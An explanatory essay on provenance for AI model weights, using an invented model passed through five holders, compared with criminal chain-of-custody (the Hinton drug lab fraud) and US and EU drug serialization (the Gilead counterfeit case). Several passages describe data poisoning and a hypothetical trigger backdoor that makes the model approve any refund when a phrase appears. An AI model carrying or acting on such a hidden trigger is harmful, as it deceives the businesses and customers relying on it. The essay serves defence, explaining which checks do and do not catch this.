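# Verifiable provenance for AI model weights as they change hands

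## What a record of origin for model weights has to show

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. A language model uses billions of these numbers to calculate its next word from a stretch of text. When training ends, the developer saves the weights to files, and anyone with those files and fairly ordinary software has a working copy of the model. Provenance is the record of where a set of weights came from, who has held it since, and what they did to it.

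Weight files can be very large. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download the weights. According to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (2026), it was then the largest open-weight model in the world. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.56 terabytes according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). On Hugging Face, a model hub (a site that hosts models for download), one user's copy of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* splits the weights into 96 files of up to 17 gigabytes each.

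A recipient cannot check model weights by reading them, as a programmer can with source code. The programmer can find the lines that check a password and see whether somebody added a second password. A weight file holds an enormous table of decimals, and no single entry means anything by itself. Researchers can trace some of what goes on inside a model, but nobody can tell from reading the table what the model will do with a customer's refund request. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes models as "inherently opaque" and adds that recipients often cannot inspect the training data or the training process either. Recipients therefore have to rely on tests, which sample only some of what a model might do, and on evidence about the model's history.

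### One model, five transfers

The example here is an invented language model, Heron, from an invented developer, Larch. Heron has 70 billion weights at 16 bits each, for a total of 140 gigabytes, and it changes hands five times.

By the time Larch uploads Heron to a hub, someone may have slipped poisoned examples into the training data. CoSAI also warns that an insider could alter the weights after training and before publication, in which case Larch would publish and vouch for files that its training run didn't produce.

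Next, a volunteer named Tam downloads Heron to make a smaller version. He may get files that Larch never uploaded, either because an intruder took over Larch's account and replaced the originals or because Tam clicked on a page whose name looks like Larch's.

Tam then quantizes the model, which means storing its weights at lower precision so that it takes up less memory and runs on cheaper machines. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes a scheme in which the program cuts the weights into small blocks, chooses a scale for each block, and replaces every weight with a small whole number, often one that fits in 4 bits. To run the model, software multiplies each whole number by its block's scale, which gives roughly the old weight. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.1037 becomes 5 and returns as 0.10. Quantization shrinks Heron to around 40 gigabytes. Developers sometimes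 quantize their own models. Moonshot must have stored most of K3 at low precision, because its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits each. But Liu and Tsai note that the quantizer is usually a third party, as Tam is here.

The third transfer is Tam's upload of the small copy, under his own account and in GGUF, a file format popular for models that run on personal computers. He may have started from last year's Heron by mistake or changed the model on purpose. Comparing his files with Larch's byte for byte would not show whether he did either, because quantization changes the weights even when the person doing it is honest.

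Deskside, a company that sells customer-service chat to banks, downloads Tam's copy. Its engineers fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on old support tickets, and they may not record that they did. The banks see only the model's answers, so they would have a hard time noticing if Deskside switched to a cheaper model and went on advertising Heron. Companies like Deskside matter a good deal for open-weight models. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes outside providers' infrastructure as becoming, in effect, part of a model's distribution system.

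Finally, a larger company, Corvane, buys Deskside and acquires the weights. The engineer who picked Tam's file has left, and the sale documents describe the model as proprietary and developed in-house. Corvane may be paying for something Deskside never made and taking on duties it doesn't know about. Moonshot's licence for an earlier model, Kimi K2, contains a real example of such a duty. As Willison quotes it, a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2", and the condition extends to models that other people derive from K2. If Heron came with similar terms, Corvane could break them without knowing that it owned any Heron weights.

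The chain is invented but realistic. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) observes that open-weight models often result from many stages of modification and redistribution, frequently across jurisdictions, which gives any single participant more room to introduce harmful behaviour and makes it harder to work out who is accountable. The paper calls for provenance methods, such as watermarks in the weights and statistical tests of descent, that can identify a model and show how it has been modified since release. Its review of the technical reports for widely used open-weight models, including the most downloaded 2025 release from each of ten organisations, found no mention of such methods, though it cautions that a developer may use a method without reporting it.

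Most of what can go wrong with Heron falls into three categories. A model is *tampered* with if someone changed it after its release without the recipient's knowledge, as the intruder did in Larch's account. It is *backdoored* if it contains hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, Heron might approve any refund when the message includes the phrase "copper lantern" and otherwise behave correctly. A model is *mislabelled* if it is not the model that its holder says it is. Tampering is one way to put in a backdoor, but a backdoor can also have been there since training, without any tampering. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating models and datasets, argues that attacks at different stages make it necessary to verify integrity at every step of the pipeline. That is sensible and would catch the intruder's change, but if the "copper lantern" backdoor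 had been there since training, it would pass the integrity checks at all five handovers.

### Four claims that come apart

A recipient of Heron might want proof of any of four claims:

- *Integrity*: the bytes have not changed since some stated moment, such as Larch's upload.
- *Origin*: a particular party released them.
- *Lineage*: they derive from a particular model, or from none, by a particular process.
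- *Behaviour*: the model does certain things and does not do others.

CoSAI sorts claims a little differently, into integrity, provenance (this model came out of process P with inputs I) and general properties such as a test score. Each of its formulas ends with "as attested by identity A", and origin in that scheme is this identity. It deserves its own category because people forge it separately from the rest.

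Suppose a contractor planted the copper lantern in Heron's training data, and Larch trained and published the model without noticing. Heron still pays out on the trigger, even though integrity, origin and lineage all hold. The files on the hub are exactly those Larch uploaded, Larch did release them, and it trained the model from scratch as its documentation describes.

Now a start-up downloads Heron, renames it Kestrel and sells it as its own work. The claimed lineage is false, but the start-up did release Kestrel, the files have not changed since then, and the model performs as well as advertised because Heron does.

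A model's stated origin can be false even when its descent, behavior and integrity are as claimed. For example, a stranger might honestly quantize Heron but upload the result under Tam's name because people trust Tam. The copy descends from Heron, behaves like it, and hasn't been changed since the upload, but Tam had nothing to do with it. Integrity can also fail by accident. If a bad disk flips one bit in one weight of Tam's real file, the model will keep answering support tickets, most likely with no detectable difference.

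Unchanged bytes preserve whatever behaviour the model had at signing. In the contractor's case, that includes a backdoor the provider never intended, which the signature protects along with everything else. Even careful documents can lose these distinctions, as when CoSAI writes that model signing guarantees that nobody altered the provider's intended behaviour. CoSAI concedes elsewhere that signing does not by itself guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

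### Hashes, signatures and records

The tools for checking these claims are mostly older than AI. The simplest is the hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash whatever the size of the file. The same file always gives the same hash, and any change, however small, gives a different one. *Hash Functions*, a set of course slides (Osterrieder, 2025), demonstrates this with the words "blockchain" and "Blockchain", which differ by a single bit in the standard encoding of text. Their hashes begin ef7797e1 and 625da44e and differ in 130 of the 256 bits, about as many as the hashes of two unrelated words.

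Comparing hashes works just as well on model weights. Hugging Face's page *K2 / model-00003-of-00027.safetensors* displays the SHA-256 hash of one 4.86-gigabyte weight file, so anyone who downloads the file can recompute the hash and compare. A match rules out a garbled download, but not tampering by an intruder who controls the page. Krzyzanowski (2026) points out in *Authenticating Messages with Shared Secrets* that whoever replaces a file can replace its hash too, because hashing requires no secret. *Cryptographic Hashes*, a chapter of Berkeley's CS 161 textbook, makes the same point about Ubuntu downloads. The comparison is useful only if the recipient has good reason to trust the published hash.

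A digital signature provides such a reason. Larch generates two mathematically related keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. It uses the private key to compute a signature from Heron's hash. Anyone can use the public key to check the signature against the files, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key. A valid signature is therefore evidence of both integrity and origin, but only if the public key belongs to Larch and no one has stolen the private key, which the mathematics cannot guarantee.

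A model is a folder of files that includes the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the model handles. The developer lists all the files and their hashes in a manifest and signs that, rather than signing each file separately, which CoSAI recommends against. A recipient checks the one signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. A good manifest also includes the model's name and version. Krzyzanowski explains that if a check covers a file but not its version number, an attacker can change the number, and the receiver will accept "an intact file under a false description". For Heron, that would mean Larch's real files from last year, with known faults, being offered as this year's release.

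An attestation is a signed statement about how someone made something, or about what is running. It can come from a person, from the system that built the files, or from hardware. Some processors, for example, have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a statement of what it has loaded. Tam might attest that he made his file from Larch's, identifying each file by its hash and naming the program and version he used. That is a lineage claim, and the signature shows only that Tam made the claim. As Liu and Tsai write, a cheating quantizer "signs its own backdoored Q just as validly", where Q is the compressed copy. CoSAI recommends that recipients decide in advance whose statements to believe, and stop believing people whose statements turn out to be false. This is reasonable, but somebody still has to discover the first lie by other means.

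An audit trail is a running record of who did what to a model and when, with the hashes of the files before and after each event. Deskside's entry for the fine-tuning would begin with the hash of Tam's copy and end with the hash of the new weights. If each entry starts with the hash that ended the previous one, a missing step shows up as a gap. Whoever keeps the record can still rewrite it from the beginning, so some systems publish entries in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can edit unnoticed.

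### Perfect copies

Copying a weight file produces the same bits, so the copy has the same hash and Larch's signature remains valid on it. No examination of the two files could establish which is the original, because the word "original" no longer distinguishes one from the other. A serial number inside the file would be copied too. This makes the origin of weights harder to record than that of physical objects. A forged painting has different canvas and cracks from the original, and a stolen painting is missing from its owner's wall.

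Because copies are exact, Deskside can take Heron from any mirror, even a disreputable one, and if the hashes match Larch's signed manifest, it has what Larch released. But the files do not record the route they took to reach Deskside. On Hugging Face, one user's upload of another Moonshot model carries the site's note *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*, which identifies the source, but the weights would be identical without the note.

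No one can recall the copies, either. When OpenAI found in 2025 that an update to GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, had made the model excessively flattering, it returned to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face and can't be withdrawn from people who already have it. Copies of weights that a company means to keep private can't be recalled either. Deskside could give Corvane an unbroken audit trail for its fine-tuned Heron, with every hash correct, and still be unable to prove that the engineer who left did not take a copy.

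## Chain of custody in criminal evidence

Police and courts have long used a chain of custody to show that an object in a courtroom is the one an officer picked up months or years earlier. It is a record, in date order, of who held the item, where they stored it and when it changed hands. It resembles the audit trail that Deskside might keep for Heron, but defence lawyers have spent decades looking for weaknesses in chain-of-custody records.

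### From the scene to the witness stand

The *Evidence Management Steering Committee Report* (2025), by specialists whom the US government agencies NIST and NIJ brought together, sets out the steps for handling evidence. Suppose an officer finds a bag of white powder in a car. She collects it, opens a custody record, packages the bag, marks the package, seals it and checks her work before putting the package into temporary storage. The mark, usually a case number and an item number, distinguishes this bag from hundreds like it. The seal is often tape with her initials across the edge. Anyone can cut the tape, but it is hard to do so without leaving a trace.

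At intake, a clerk compares the item's packaging, mark and seal with the paperwork and sets the item aside if something is wrong. Whenever the item later leaves the shelf for the laboratory or the court, the people handing it over and receiving it should each log the transfer. At trial, a witness testifies that it is the same item.

The legal test is fairly easy to pass. Under Rule 901, in the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Article IX. Authentication and Identification* (2011), whoever offers an exhibit must produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that it "is what the proponent claims it is". For a distinctive object, such as an odd-looking knife, a witness who recognises it can be enough. Bags of powder look much alike, so prosecutors in drug cases rely heavily on the custody record.

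A missing entry rarely keeps an exhibit out of court. In the first footnote of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the majority wrote that prosecutors must establish the chain of custody but need not call everyone who handled the evidence. It quoted an earlier appeals ruling that gaps "normally go to the weight of the evidence rather than its admissibility", so the jury hears about the gap and decides how far to trust the exhibit. A stricter rule would exclude a good deal of sound evidence because of clerical errors. But the current rule depends on someone weighing the evidence, and the same opinion cites an estimate that nearly 95% of convictions come from guilty pleas, where no jury considers the gap.

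The main dispute in *Melendez-Diaz* was about sworn laboratory certificates. Boston police had found bags of powder in a cruiser after driving three suspects to the station, and the prosecution relied at trial on the certificates, which stated that the powder contained cocaine. The defendant didn't know which tests the analysts had run. The Court held that he had a right to question them in person. The majority mentioned documented cases of "drylabbing", in which analysts report results for tests they never ran, and argued that the prospect of cross-examination would deter such fraud. The analysts worked for the Massachusetts public health department's State Laboratory Institute, where, three years after the ruling, a chemist admitted to drylabbing.

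### Copying a disk for court

With digital evidence, the content usually matters more than the device. Guttman, White and Walraven (2022), in *Digital Evidence Preservation*, guidance for evidence handlers from the US standards agency NIST, recommend making a copy, called an image, and note that police may then return the device to its owner. They also warn that an unpowered solid-state drive can't be relied on to stay readable for even a year, so an evidence unit may have to move the contents to new media while the case is still open. Police sometimes copy a server in the field without taking the machine. In all these cases the evidence is a pattern of bits, as model weights are, and examiners need a way to show that the pattern hasn't changed.

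Even plugging in a seized drive can change it, because most operating systems update access times and write other data. Rolling Thunder Security's *IR & Forensics* therefore recommends a write blocker, a device that sits between the drive and the examiner's computer and prevents writes to the drive. The examiner copies the drive through the blocker, computes a hash of the copy and records it on the custody form. Before analysis, she hashes the copy again and compares the two values, a check that a defence expert can repeat years later.

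The same guide's sample hash for a disk image, which begins e3b0c442, is the SHA-256 hash of an empty file. It is only a placeholder, but an examiner who had copied nothing and logged that value would get a match at every later check, so a match alone does not show that any evidence was copied.

Guttman and colleagues point out that a device that can still reach Wi-Fi or a phone network may let outsiders change its data before police collect it. If they do, a hash taken afterwards will match the altered data. ISO/IEC 27037 (2012) accordingly starts before the hash, and covers identifying, collecting, acquiring (copying) and preserving potential digital evidence. One of its aims is to help jurisdictions exchange such evidence. The European edition (ISO/IEC, 2016) includes an annex on the minimum documentation for a transfer and another on the skills of the people who handle the evidence first.

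American courts now accept a hash comparison without a live witness. Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* explains that, since December 2017, Rule 902(14) has let a party authenticate a digital copy with a written certification. A qualified person certifies the "process of digital identification" that ties the copy to its source. In the usual case, according to the legal publisher JD Supra, the copy's hash is identical to the original's. This seems a reasonable use of hashing, and it saves the cost of calling a forensic expert to testify that the hashes match.

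The certificate covers only the copying. If somebody planted a fake message on a phone before the police seized it, the image contains the fake too, and the hashes still match. Even with an exact copy, two examiners may search the data in different ways and find different subsets of what is relevant, according to NIST's *Digital Investigation Techniques* (2022).

Convincing AI-generated fakes have made judges less comfortable with the easy test in Rule 901. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) was considering a possible Rule 901(c) on deepfakes. Once an opponent had plausibly suggested that an item was fake, the party offering it would have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. A spotless custody record wouldn't help much, since a fake can have one from the moment its maker hands it over.

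### The Hinton drug laboratory

Annie Dookhan was a chemist from 2003 to 2012 at the William A. Hinton State Laboratory Institute in Boston, which tested suspected drugs for the police. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Investigation of the Drug Laboratory at the William A. Hinton State Laboratory* (2014) describes a custody system that looked adequate as designed. About 50,000 samples a year went from the police to the evidence office, on to a chemist, back to the evidence office, and back to the police. Staff scanned a barcode into a database called FoxPro at each of these four transfers, and also logged the two between the evidence office and the chemist by hand in a book. Two chemists normally tested each sample and signed a notarised certificate.

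Dookhan later admitted to dry labbing for two to three years. As the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court recounts in *Commonwealth v. Scott* (2014), she grouped samples that looked alike, tested a few and reported results for all of them. At least a few times, she contaminated a sample to turn a negative result into a positive one. The second chemist's test offered little protection against contamination, because the first chemist prepared the material for it.

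The custody system couldn't detect any of this. A sample could leave the safe, sit untested on Dookhan's bench and go back to the police with every barcode and signature in order. Her output was a warning sign, though. In 2004 she reported results for 8,391 samples, while the next most productive chemist averaged 3,640 a year. After *Melendez-Diaz*, chemists had to spend much more time in court and everyone's output fell, but hers soon recovered. The prospect of cross-examination didn't deter her. In 2010 she spent about 200 hours on court appearances and still analysed 6,466 samples, nearly twice as many as anyone else.

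Her supervisors audited a month of her work in January 2010, but they only checked whether she had filled in the forms. According to the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General, one sample in that audit had tested positive for cocaine in her own preliminary test. The confirming instrument then found no cocaine on two runs and a strong signal on a third. The supervisors missed this because they didn't look at the underlying data. A colleague who suspected her began using a much better check, secretly examining her discarded microscope slides to see whether she was really doing the tests.

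The custody records eventually exposed Dookhan, for a different offence. On June 16, 2011, an evidence officer typing in results noticed that FoxPro wasn't filling in the chemist's name, which it should have done for any sample the office had scanned out. Her supervisor had put earlier cases down to a computer glitch, but this time checked and found that Dookhan had taken 90 samples without signing for them. On June 20, three managers saw the blank lines in the logbook. By the next day, somebody had filled them in with an evidence officer's initials and the date June 14. The officer hadn't been at work since the managers saw the blanks, so they knew the initials were forged.

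Investigators later reviewed the records for 2006 to 2012 and found about 1,340 samples with some internal custody entry missing, well under one per cent of the total. Most of the gaps were trivial, such as a chemist forgetting to initial one line in a long batch. But 196 samples had no record of going to a chemist or coming back, and by the office's figures at least 159 of those were Dookhan's. Sorting the gaps by chemist would have given anyone good reason to ask questions, but nobody did. The New England Innocence Project's *Annie Dookhan is Not the Point* (2014) blames the lack of any feedback independent of management, which kept outsiders from seeing the laboratory's problems.

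After the forgery, managers moved Dookhan to a desk job but waited more than five months to tell senior health officials. The full story came out only in 2012, when the state police took over the laboratory and questioned her. By then she had helped to test samples in an estimated 40,000 or more cases, and she told investigators she might not be able to say which tests she had done properly. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ruled that courts would presume misconduct in any case where Dookhan had signed the certificate as either chemist, so those defendants didn't have to prove it. In April 2017, a judge ordered the dismissal of 21,587 cases, according to the court's *Supreme Judicial Court Dismisses Over 21,000 Cases* (2017). The American Civil Liberties Union called it the largest single dismissal of convictions in US history, as CBS News reported in *Court Formally Tosses Over 21,000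 Tainted Drug Cases* (2017).

Many of the samples in those 21,587 cases probably were drugs, but nobody could separate Dookhan's real results from her invented ones. When the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General retested the laboratory's samples that had originally given inconsistent results, it found no widespread inaccuracy. It did find that the laboratory had been classifying two legal substances as illegal, an error that careful custody would not have caught.

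### Custody of a weight file

Weights have one large advantage over powder, because a matching hash can make up for a gap in the custody record. If Heron sits for a month on a server where anyone at Deskside could have altered it, and its hash still matches a trustworthy earlier one, Deskside doesn't need to find out who logged in. Once Tam quantizes the model or Deskside fine-tunes it, the hash changes, and a recipient has to rely on Tam's or Deskside's record of the work.

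The earlier hash must also predate any substitution. If Larch hashes Heron as soon as training ends, recipients can detect any later substitution. But if no one hashes the files until Tam has downloaded them, and an intruder has already replaced them, Tam's hash will match the intruder's version and later checks against it will not detect the substitution.

Someone other than the current holder should keep a copy of that hash. Dookhan's colleagues caught the forged initials because three of them had seen the blank page the day before. If she had filled it in before they saw it, they might have missed the forgery. Larch could avoid relying on luck by giving the hash to an outside party, or publishing it in a transparency log, before it uploads the model.

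The record needs to name each holder, preferably with a digital signature, since anyone can copy initials. Names also help to limit the damage after a failure. After misconduct at a state drug lab, Massachusetts could identify the suspect cases because chemists had signed their certificates, although this took a review of some 3.5 million laboratory documents. Similarly, if one holder of a model turned out to have been planting backdoors, every company with that person's name in its records would know to stop using their files. Companies that had recorded only "downloaded from Hugging Face" would have to work out whether they were affected.

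Hinton's two-chemist system suggests a further precaution. If Corvane hires an outside laboratory to test Deskside's model and Deskside supplies the test copy, that copy may be cleaner than the one Corvane is buying. Corvane can easily check for this by having the laboratory record the hash of the files it tested and comparing it with the hash of the files Corvane receives at closing.

None of these measures shows that the first holder can be trusted. An officer who plants a bag of cocaine and then seals, labels and logs it correctly creates a perfect chain of custody, and Larch's record would look just as good for a version of Heron with the contractor's backdoor in it. A second laboratory can test the powder and settle whether it is cocaine, but one testing Heron could run thousands of refund requests and miss the backdoor because none of them mentioned a copper lantern.

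## Serial numbers on medicines and the forged paperwork that got past them

A bottle of medicine passes between separate businesses, whereas the people who handle a bag of evidence mostly work for the same government. The manufacturer sells the bottle to a wholesaler, which may sell it to a second or third before it reaches a pharmacy. Each buyer has to decide whether the bottles are what the seller claims, usually without knowing much about the earlier owners. Deskside is in a similar position when it downloads Tam's copy of Heron. The United States and the European Union both regulate medicine sales through systems based on serialization, which means giving every package its own number.

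### What travels with an American bottle

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act became law on 27 November 2013. It covers most prescription drugs and applies to the manufacturers, repackagers, wholesalers and pharmacies that deal in them.

Each package carries a product identifier made up of a product code, a serial number, a lot number (the manufacturing batch) and an expiry date, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's guide *What do I need to know about supply chain security requirements*. The identifier appears in readable text and in a barcode. Two bottles from the same batch differ only in the serial number.

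Under the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the seller must also hand over two documents. The transaction information gives the drug's name and strength, the number of containers, the lot, the date, and the names and addresses of buyer and seller. In the transaction statement, the seller declares that it is authorised to trade, bought from an authorised firm, and did not knowingly ship a suspect product or alter the transaction history. Until November 2023 sellers also passed on that history, which listed the earlier sales back to the manufacturer. People in the trade call these papers a pedigree.

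Even an honest pedigree could omit the lot number and the date of the first sale if it came from a wholesaler that bought directly from the manufacturer, so a pharmacy couldn't always compare the lot on the bottle with the lot in the pedigree.

Firms may trade only with authorised partners. To be authorised, a wholesaler must hold a valid licence and report it to the FDA each year. Buyers can look wholesalers up in the FDA's public database.

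A wholesaler or pharmacy that doubts a package can send the package's identifier to the manufacturer, which has 24 hours to answer whether it assigned that identifier. If it didn't, the manufacturer must treat the package as suspect. Anyone holding a suspect product must keep it apart from stock for sale and investigate. A pharmacy must check the identifiers on at least three of the suspect packages or a tenth of them, whichever is more. If the product proves illegitimate, the holder takes it out of the supply chain, keeps a sample for laboratory tests, and within 24 hours notifies the FDA and any direct trading partners that may have received it. Firms keep their transaction and investigation records for at least six years.

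Congress gave the industry ten years to build this system. From 2015 firms traced medicines by lot, so a pedigree might show that 156 bottles from various batches had changed hands but not which 156. The Act required manufacturers to put serial numbers on their packages from November 2017. Wholesalers could deal only in numbered packages from November 2019, and pharmacies from November 2020. Package-level tracing formally took effect on 27 November 2023. Sellers must now send electronic records that include the serial number of every package in the sale. Firms no longer pass along the whole history, but they need systems that can gather the record of each sale back to the manufacturer when an official, or an authorised partner investigating a suspect product, asks for it.

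The FDA delayed enforcement for a year and then gave larger firms staggered deadlines through 2025. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FDA Launches Small Dispenser Assessment, Grants DSCSA Exemptions* (2026) reported in August that the agency was exempting small pharmacies until 27 November 2027 while it studied whether they could manage the electronic exchange. FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* defines a small pharmacy as one whose owner employs no more than 25 full-time pharmacists and pharmacy technicians.

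### The European scan at the counter

The EU's rules, which have applied since February 2019 under Commission Delegated Regulation 2016/161, concentrate on the two ends of the supply chain. The manufacturer puts a tamper-evident seal and a unique serial number on each pack, and uploads the number to a shared database system before selling the pack. The pharmacist scans the pack when supplying the medicine. The system confirms that the number exists and is still active, then deactivates it. If another pharmacy later scans the same number, that pharmacy gets an alert.

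The regulation requires serial numbers random enough that a forger has less than a one in 10,000 chance of guessing a valid one. A forger can still copy a number from a real pack, but that number stops working once a pharmacist dispenses any pack that carries it.

European wholesalers have to check only some packs, such as returns and purchases from outside the manufacturer's own channels, so the database may hold little about a pack's route. American law lets investigators reconstruct the route but, unlike European law, does not require a pharmacy to mark a bottle's number as used. The lack of this requirement matters a great deal in the biggest American forgery case of recent years.

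### Real bottles with invented histories

In August 2020 a pharmacy in Brawley, California, learned that a patient had opened a sealed bottle of Biktarvy, an HIV medicine made by Gilead Sciences, and found headache pills. The pharmacy had bought the bottle from Safe Chain Solutions, a wholesaler in Maryland. More complaints about Safe Chain's bottles followed. *Declaration of Susmitha Sunkara* (2021) describes how Gilead's quality department, where Sunkara was a director, investigated eight of them. Three of the bottles contained Seroquel, an antipsychotic, and four contained a different HIV medicine from the one on the label. One patient reported that he could not speak or walk after taking a tablet.

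Most of the bottles appeared to be Gilead's own. Somebody had emptied them, refilled them and glued on a new foil seal. Laboratory tests found traces of two seals or two adhesives on five of the eight. In another case somebody had put a label for Descovy, another Gilead HIV medicine, on the type of bottle used for an older drug.

All eight bottles had false pedigrees. According to the papers for the California bottle, Gilead had sold it to Drogueria Betances in Puerto Rico, which sold it to Gentek, which sold it to Safe Chain. Betances is one of only sixteen distributors to which Gilead sold these medicines in the United States. But Gilead's sales records showed that it had never sold Betances anything from that lot, and Betances confirmed that Gentek wasn't a customer.

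Other pedigrees named AmerisourceBergen, a large American wholesaler. According to one, Gilead sold it a bottle in August 2019, four months before Gilead manufactured the lot. Another listed a sale in January 2021, though Gilead had shipped the entire lot by August 2020. An AmerisourceBergen spokeswoman said the company had used its own transaction data to confirm that the counterfeits never passed through its facilities, according to BioSpace's *Gilead Alleges $250 Million of Counterfeit HIV Drugs Were Sold*.

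Naming a well-known distributor made the papers more convincing to a pharmacist, but it also gave investigators a company to call. They could ask Betances whether Gentek was a customer, and the forgers had no way to change Betances's own customer list.

Gilead sued in July 2021, under seal so it could seize stock before the defendants hid it. When the court unsealed the case in January 2022, Gilead was alleging that distributors had sold pharmacies 85,247 counterfeit bottles, worth about $250 million, over two years. Its definition of "counterfeit" included genuine medicine in altered packaging or with false papers. Many of the bottles had come from HIV patients, often homeless or addicted to drugs, who sold their prescriptions for cash. Axios' *Gilead says ring of drug suppliers sold counterfeit HIV medication* reports that several defendants, including Safe Chain, denied knowingly selling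 counterfeits.

Gilead Sciences' *Second Amended Complaint* (2021) alleges that, for one order, Safe Chain gave the pharmacy a pedigree showing that Gilead had sold directly to Gentek. Anyone who knew Gilead's distributors could have recognised this as false. The version Safe Chain later sent to Gilead added a sale through Betances. The date stamps inside the two PDF files were six weeks apart, and the second file was dated three days before Gilead received it.

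Safe Chain's lawyer then wrote that the company had a new supplier, which bought from an authorised distributor called Cesar Castillo. The lawyer said Safe Chain had contacted Cesar Castillo to confirm the supplier's account number. Gilead contacted Cesar Castillo too. According to Gilead, the distributor had never heard of Safe Chain or the supplier, and had never sold a Gilead product to another wholesaler. Gilead also sued a small Colorado company that was affiliated with the supplier and had been trading as Cesar Castillo LLC.

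The complaint also describes a way around the licensing rule. A supplier without the right licence allegedly routed its sales, on paper, through a licensed Texas wholesaler, which collected up to $1,500 an order. Safe Chain's purchase orders listed this payment as a "pass through fee". *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Motions* (Potter, Fischer and colleagues, 2021), a brief for Gilead, quotes an email in which one alleged ringleader wrote that his group "have our own custom software that produces our Pedigree".

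### What the courts decided

The count of 85,247 counterfeit bottles is Gilead's, and no court has confirmed it. Law360 reported in February 2024 that Gilead and Safe Chain had agreed to end their part of the lawsuit, with Safe Chain barred from buying certain Gilead products, so those claims never reached a trial.

The civil court did rule on a freeze of assets belonging to another distributor, Scripts Wholesale. Gilead alleged that each of the more than 54,000 Gilead-branded bottles Scripts had sold came with a fake pedigree. Scripts replied that false papers couldn't make the bottles counterfeit if the medicine inside was genuine. Donnelly (2023), in *Memorandum Decision and Order*, rejected that argument and found that Gilead was likely to win. The judge reasoned that pedigrees help a manufacturer control quality and carry out recalls, so a false one can make even a genuine bottle materially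 different from what the buyer expects. Her findings were preliminary and could be revisited at a later trial.

In October 2025 a federal jury in Florida convicted Safe Chain's founders, the brothers Patrick and Charles Boyd, of conspiring to traffic in medical products with false documentation, along with wire fraud and misbranding offences. One supplier testified that he bought HIV drugs from patients on the street, removed the prescription labels and shipped the bottles in scavenged cardboard boxes. Safe Chain's former compliance director testified that the brothers had ignored her repeated warnings, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Convicted*.

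In March 2026 the court sentenced Patrick Boyd to 18 years in prison and Charles Boyd to 20. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's later release, *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced*, the brothers bought more than 28,000 bottles for more than $92.8 million between April 2020 and September 2021. These figures are the prosecutors' account of the trial evidence, and they are much smaller than Gilead's because they cover one distributor rather than the whole alleged network.

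The trial exhibits support much of what Gilead had alleged about the pedigrees. Partnership for Safe Medicines' *USA v Adam Brosius, Patrick Boyd and Charles Boyd* reproduces an August 2020 message in which Charles Boyd told a supplier what the chain of custody "should look like", with the manufacturer first and an authorised distributor second. In a joke about disputed pedigrees two months later, Brosius, a co-owner who has since pleaded guilty, said the supplier should "just fill in whatever info you want". The brothers are appealing their convictions. Gilead is still in court over its HIV drugs. *Pharmacies Hit With Injunction In Gilead Counterfeit Drug Row* (Lidgett, 2026) reported that a New York judge temporarily barred two pharmacies in Queens in May 2026 from selling any that carry Gilead's name.

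### Which checks would have caught it

Much of this fraud could be exposed without serial numbers. Gilead disproved the pedigrees with lot numbers, dates and a few enquiries to distributors. Some were visibly false. One given to a New York pharmacy listed a direct sale from Gilead to Gentek but left the date blank. Gilead lists its authorised distributors on its website, so the pharmacist could have spotted the problem in minutes.

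Safe Chain was supposed to do these checks but had little interest in the results. According to Gilead's complaint, Gilead told Safe Chain in October 2020 that one supplier's pedigree was wrong and that the bottles should be quarantined. Safe Chain kept buying from that supplier. The Act leaves most of the checking to the firms, which works only if an honest firm later in the supply chain repeats the checks or a regulator steps in.

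The FDA was slow to act: it inspected Safe Chain in April and May 2022, months after Gilead had seized more than a thousand bottles from the company's shelves, and issued its warning letter, FDA's *Safe Chain Solutions, LLC* (2023), in June 2023. The violations included dealing with unauthorised partners, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA warns wholesaler over counterfeit drugs*. The letter was only the second of its kind to a wholesaler since the Act became law, and RAPS's *FDA warns Sterling Distributors* counts just one more up to June 2025. The agency has since pursued at least one smaller business, a medical spa that received a warning letter over a vial with no product identifier, according to Sidley's *Food, Drug, and Medical Device Update* (2026).

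Package-level checks would have caught some of the bottles, but the obvious check, asking the manufacturer whether it assigned the serial number, would have missed many of them. The number identifies only the packaging, and the forgers were reusing real packaging. Suppose a patient collects Biktarvy from one pharmacy and sells the bottle on the street, and it reaches a second pharmacy through Safe Chain. If the second pharmacist sends the serial number to Gilead, Gilead will correctly confirm that it assigned that number, even if the bottle is now full of Seroquel.

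The European scan would have stopped that bottle, because the first pharmacy would have deactivated the number and the second would have got an alert before the patient got the pills. The scan wouldn't have helped with a bottle stolen and refilled before any pharmacist had scanned it. The only protection in that case is the seal, which these forgers had learned to replace.

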